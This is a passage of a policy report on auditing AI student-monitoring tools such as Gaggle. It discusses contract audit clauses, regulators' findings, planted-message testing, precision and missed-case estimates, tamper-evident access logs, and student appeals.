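Ed Tech JPA (2024), a Californian body whose privacy terms other districts can adopt, has an agreement with Gaggle that lets it audit the company's "security and privacy measures" once a year or after unauthorised access. It must give ten business days' notice and sign a confidentiality agreement. Law Insider's *Common use of Audits Clause in Contracts* counts the same clause in about 2,900 contracts.

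A district that used this right could have found Vancouver's unlocked screenshots before reporters did. Checking whether the alerts were correct would be harder, because the clause doesn't mention accuracy. It does grant reasonable access to records about the "delivery of Services", and a determined district could argue that these include records of false alarms.

Under the current national model agreement, by contrast, the company must carry out or commission its own security audit at least once a year, and the district can ask for a copy with reasonable redactions. Williams wrote the agreement, *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, with members of a consortium of schools and software companies. EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)* dates this version to November 2025.

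There is a practical reason to have a single annual audit instead of letting each district do its own. If all of Gaggle's roughly 1,500 districts audited the company every year, it would face about six audits every working day. Many small districts would never use their audit right, so a single audit may protect more students. But the company now chooses the auditor and what to black out, and the audit has to cover only security, so a system could pass even if most of its alerts were wrong.

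If a district negotiates a stronger clause alone, other districts can't sign up to the same terms. Under Access 4 Learning Community's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), changes approved by a state's alliance of districts can be shared if the company agrees, so an alliance is the most practical place to add an accuracy test. The small committee that drafts new versions of the agreement has places for companies, alliances and neutral parties, but none reserved for parents or students.

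ESBOCES (2025), a regional education body on Long Island, made Gaggle agree to sign its Parents' Bill of Rights, as New York's student data law requires. A separate state contract, NYSED's *Appendix R Data Privacy*, has a "Right of Review and Audit" that entitles the education department to copies of a contractor's privacy policies. These policies describe what employees should do with a student's data, so an auditor would also need records of what they actually did.

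### What regulators have found

Regulators can compare many companies, which a single district can't. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited 28 education technology companies during 2024 and 2025 and published its findings in *Edtech examined* (2026). The companies included makers of safeguarding tools, according to Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*.

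Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* reports that almost 70 per cent of the firms examined had failed to recognise when they had become controllers of children's data. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and so carries most of the legal responsibility for it. Some companies had reused pupils' data for product development or AI without fully recognising their legal obligations. Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* adds that 70 per cent either failed to document data breaches or handled them incorrectly.

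The ICO made 596 recommendations, about 21 per company, and the companies accepted 98 per cent of them. Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that the ICO received no evidence that the failings had harmed children. The findings will inform a planned legal code on children's data in education.

The audits were voluntary, so the companies that took part may have been more confident than average about their practices, which would make the results more worrying. The ICO did not name the companies. Anonymity probably made them more willing to take part, but a head teacher can't tell whether the school's supplier was among those that mishandled breaches. The main findings concern contracts, transparency, retention and risk assessment, so a school can't learn from them how often a self-harm alert is right.

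Regulators' orders are public and binding, but they usually come after a failure. In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order against Illuminate Education, whose software tracks students' attendance and grades. A hacker had obtained the personal data of 10.1 million students, including health-related information. The FTC alleged that one of Illuminate's suppliers had warned it about many security weaknesses almost two years before the breach.

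Illuminate must delete data it doesn't need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. The FTC tightened its limits on data after public comments (EPIC, *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026). The proposed order imposed no fine (Mondaq, *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*), but it also required an independent security assessment at the start and every two years for a decade (PolicyRisk) and a written statement of what the company had deleted (GovTech). Three states separately secured $5.1 million (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action*, 2025).

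The warning to Illuminate is a good argument for routine audits. Well before the hacker broke in, an independent inspector could have asked to see recent security warnings and how the company had responded.

### Testing with planted messages

Outsiders can find some problems without a company's cooperation. In a child-rights audit of five AI tools used in education, reported by LSE, a London university, researchers found that MagicSchool AI switched on tracking cookies by default for users as young as 12 and exposed them to tracking by advertisers that included erotic websites. Researchers can see cookies because they are stored in the user's browser. They can't observe how a company handles an alert in the same way, because that happens on its servers and in its reviewers' offices.

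A researcher can test that part by planting messages and waiting for the alert, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT. In a school, the district would have to help by creating accounts for fictional students. The testers would fill these with several weeks of ordinary homework, in case the software treats new accounts differently. Clinicians would then write some messages that should trigger an alert and some that look alarming but are harmless. The testers would record which messages produced an alert, how long each alert took and who received it.

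Planted messages help find dangers the software misses. If the software flags 150 of 200 planted messages that deserve an alert, it catches about 75 per cent of messages like those, give or take 6 percentage points. But real teenagers may write less clearly than the clinicians who write the planted messages, so the rate for real messages could be lower.

The method is much weaker at proving that false alarms are rare. Lightspeed told Teen Vogue that its AI looks for signs of distress, "not things like bad words or flirting". If testers planted 200 harmless messages with swearing or flirting and received no alerts, the real false-alarm rate for such messages could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. In a district where students write a million such messages a year, that rate would produce about 15,000 false alarms a year.

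A planted suicide threat can also cause harm by sending the police to somebody's house or delaying a reviewer from reading a real threat. The testers need a district official who knows about the test and can stop the response. They should also plant only a few messages at a time.

### What a useful audit would measure

Auditors can answer most of the important questions about these systems without reading teenagers' private writing. This partly addresses the concern that an audit lets yet another stranger read it.

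| What to measure | How | Private writing the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Clinicians judge a random sample of alerts again | The sampled passages |
| Missed cases | Planted messages; comparison with students whom counsellors found in other ways | None |
| Differences between groups | Pairs of planted messages that differ in one detail | None |
| Who opened which record | Access logs | None |
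| How long data stay | Plant an unusual phrase and search for it after the deletion date, including in backups | None |
| What followed each alert | Coded outcomes, such as counselling, discipline, police or hospital | None, though the outcomes are sensitive too |

A random sample of alerts is enough to estimate precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If a district had 1,200 alerts in a year and clinicians judged 70 of a random 200 to be correct, precision would be about 35 per cent, with a plausible range of 29 to 41 per cent. Nobody would have to reread the other 1,000. The clinicians should judge the passages without knowing what the school decided, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

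Sampling doesn't work for finding the at-risk students whom the software misses. In the imaginary district where 0.1 per cent of 100,000 students are at risk, the software never flags almost 99,000 students, and 20 of those are at risk. An auditor would have to read the writing of about 5,000 unflagged students, on average, to find one of them.

A better method starts with students whose difficulties are already known. Suppose the software correctly flags 60 students in a year, and counsellors learn of 40 at-risk students in other ways, such as from friends or parents. If 20 students are on both lists, the software caught half of those the counsellors found. If it also catches half of all at-risk students, there are about 120 in total:

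total at risk ≈ (60 × 40) / 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 students, so about 40 would be on neither list. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a student more likely to be on the other. In practice, a student who writes openly about suicide may also be more likely to tell a friend, and one who hides it may be missed by both lists. The software would then catch fewer than half of the students, and more than 40 would be on neither list. The counsellors' list must also exclude students they learned about from an alert.

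A district would need to know who is LGBTQ+ to compare false alarms for those students with false alarms for others, and it should not create such a list. Testers can instead put the sentence "I can't stop thinking about my girlfriend" in the accounts of a fictional boy and a fictional girl and see whether the software treats them differently. This test would reveal bias in the software, but not in how principals respond to alerts.

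Outside criticism can change what a system flags. Mollenkamp reported that Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in 2023, after claims that its service discriminated against LGBTQ+ students. The company attributed the change to greater acceptance of LGBTQ+ young people.

### Access for researchers and reports for the public

Independent researchers could answer questions that an annual audit can't, such as whether flagged students do better a year later. Under the national model agreement, their access to the data depends largely on the district. A company may use data without names or other identifying details to improve its products and "to demonstrate the effectiveness of the Services", even after the contract ends. It generally can't give those data to an outside researcher unless the district directs or permits it. Without the district's permission, a company can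 therefore publish a flattering study based on data that independent researchers can't examine.

A secure system like the one that held the donated Instagram messages would let researchers run their analysis and take away only totals. If someone has to read passages, a clinician could read them inside the system without being able to download them.

An auditor or researcher who reads recent messages may discover a student in danger whom no one else has noticed. It would be indefensible to record the case and do nothing. Any study that involves reading such messages therefore needs a way to re-identify students and a counsellor ready to respond, so the students' anonymity can't be complete.

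The public needs less detail. A district could publish the number of alerts, the share that were correct, the share that arrived outside school hours, and how many led to counselling, discipline or contact with the police. The EU already requires companies that scan private messages for abuse to publish error rates. A school with two or three alerts should combine its figures with those of other schools, or classmates might work out who the alerts were about.

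Publishing performance figures can also encourage the wrong behaviour. A company judged only on precision could raise its cut-off, send fewer alerts and miss more students at risk. Reports should therefore include an estimate of missed cases, and everyone should use the same definition of a correct alert.

### Who opened the record

An access log records who opened a student's file, when, and what they did with it. It can reveal, for example, that a principal read a student's old self-harm alerts the night before the student's suspension hearing. Collins and colleagues list improper disclosure of a student's flagged status as one of the harms of monitoring, and a log is one of the few ways to trace it.

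An ordinary log is weak evidence because an administrator may be able to edit it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The software computes a digital fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry 50 = H(entry 50, fingerprint of entry 49)

Here H is a function that produces a completely different result if even one letter changes. If someone later alters entry 12, its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it change. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day, such as the state education department. The outsider learns nothing about any student from it but can later tell if someone has rewritten the log.

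The log can't fully record who sees students' data. Vancouver's screenshots opened without a password, so a log could have shown that somebody used the link, but not who. It also won't show that an employee photographed the screen. Because the log lists students with alerts, it needs to use code numbers instead of names and have its own access restrictions.

Logs should also cover disclosures to anyone outside the school. Jim Siegl of the Future of Privacy Forum told Mollenkamp that districts that don't read their contracts carefully may unknowingly authorise a company to give student data to the police.

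### The student's own check

The student often knows better than any auditor whether a flagged sentence was a song lyric, a joke or a cry for help. The national model agreement requires districts to set up a way to review student data and request changes or deletion. Its definition of student data covers anything a company has "inferred", which should include a risk score, but the definition in Gaggle's 2024 contract with Ed Tech JPA doesn't include that word.

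The right to correct an alert belongs to a student's parents until she is 18, so a 15-year-old who wants to correct one about her sexuality may have to ask the people she is hiding it from. If she contacts the company herself, it must refer her to the district. The company then has up to 30 days to answer the district's request, and by then a suspension may be over.

Under a fairer procedure, the school would tell the student about an alert once the immediate danger has passed and let her challenge it herself. Someone who did not handle the alert should decide the appeal within days. If she succeeds, the school should correct its record and inform everyone who received the alert, since her teacher may otherwise go on treating her as a danger. A counsellor who still thinks she is at risk can continue to offer help without keeping a false statement on file.

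Appeals are a poor measure of the software's overall accuracy. Students it missed have nothing to appeal, and students whose flags a reviewer dismissed usually never learn they were flagged. But appeals can reveal patterns. If ten students in one school successfully challenge flags on the same poetry assignment, the district can fix the setting that caused those flags.

### Cost, secrecy and evasion

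Companies can fairly object that audits cost money that schools might otherwise spend on counsellors. Wallis (2026), in *Witness Testimony*, told Vermont legislators that one district pays an extra $1 per student a year just for help with data agreements. Sharing an audit would greatly reduce the cost per student. A thorough audit with a hypothetical price of $300,000 would cost five cents for each of the six million students Gaggle monitors. The EDDS Institute, which audits education technology, examined ten widely used platforms between September and December 2025, so audits covering several companies are feasible.

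A shared audit would still miss local mistakes, because each district can change its own keywords and settings, so districts would also need a smaller check of their own. If staff spent five minutes recording the outcome of each alert, 1,200 alerts a year would take 100 hours. Withholding records can cost a district more than releasing them. The Lawrence district estimated that the students' records request could involve about 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The court later ordered the district to pay far more than that in legal fees.

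Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to audits. An auditor can measure precision and missed cases, and check that data is deleted, without seeing the code, and can sign a confidentiality agreement before examining anything that would help a competitor.

Publishing some details of these systems would make them easier to evade. A groomer who knew which phrases raise an alert could avoid them, and so could a student who wanted to hide a suicide plan. This justifies keeping some keywords from the public, but an auditor should still see the full list and be free to report that it includes words such as "gay". The risk of evasion is no reason to hide error rates, because knowing that 35 per cent of a classifier's alerts are correct doesn't help anyone evade it.

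Companies might prefer to choose their own auditors, but an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A state alliance of districts could choose the auditor instead and add the cost to every member's contract. The auditor would send the full report to the districts and the regulator, and publish a version without students' details or the keyword list.
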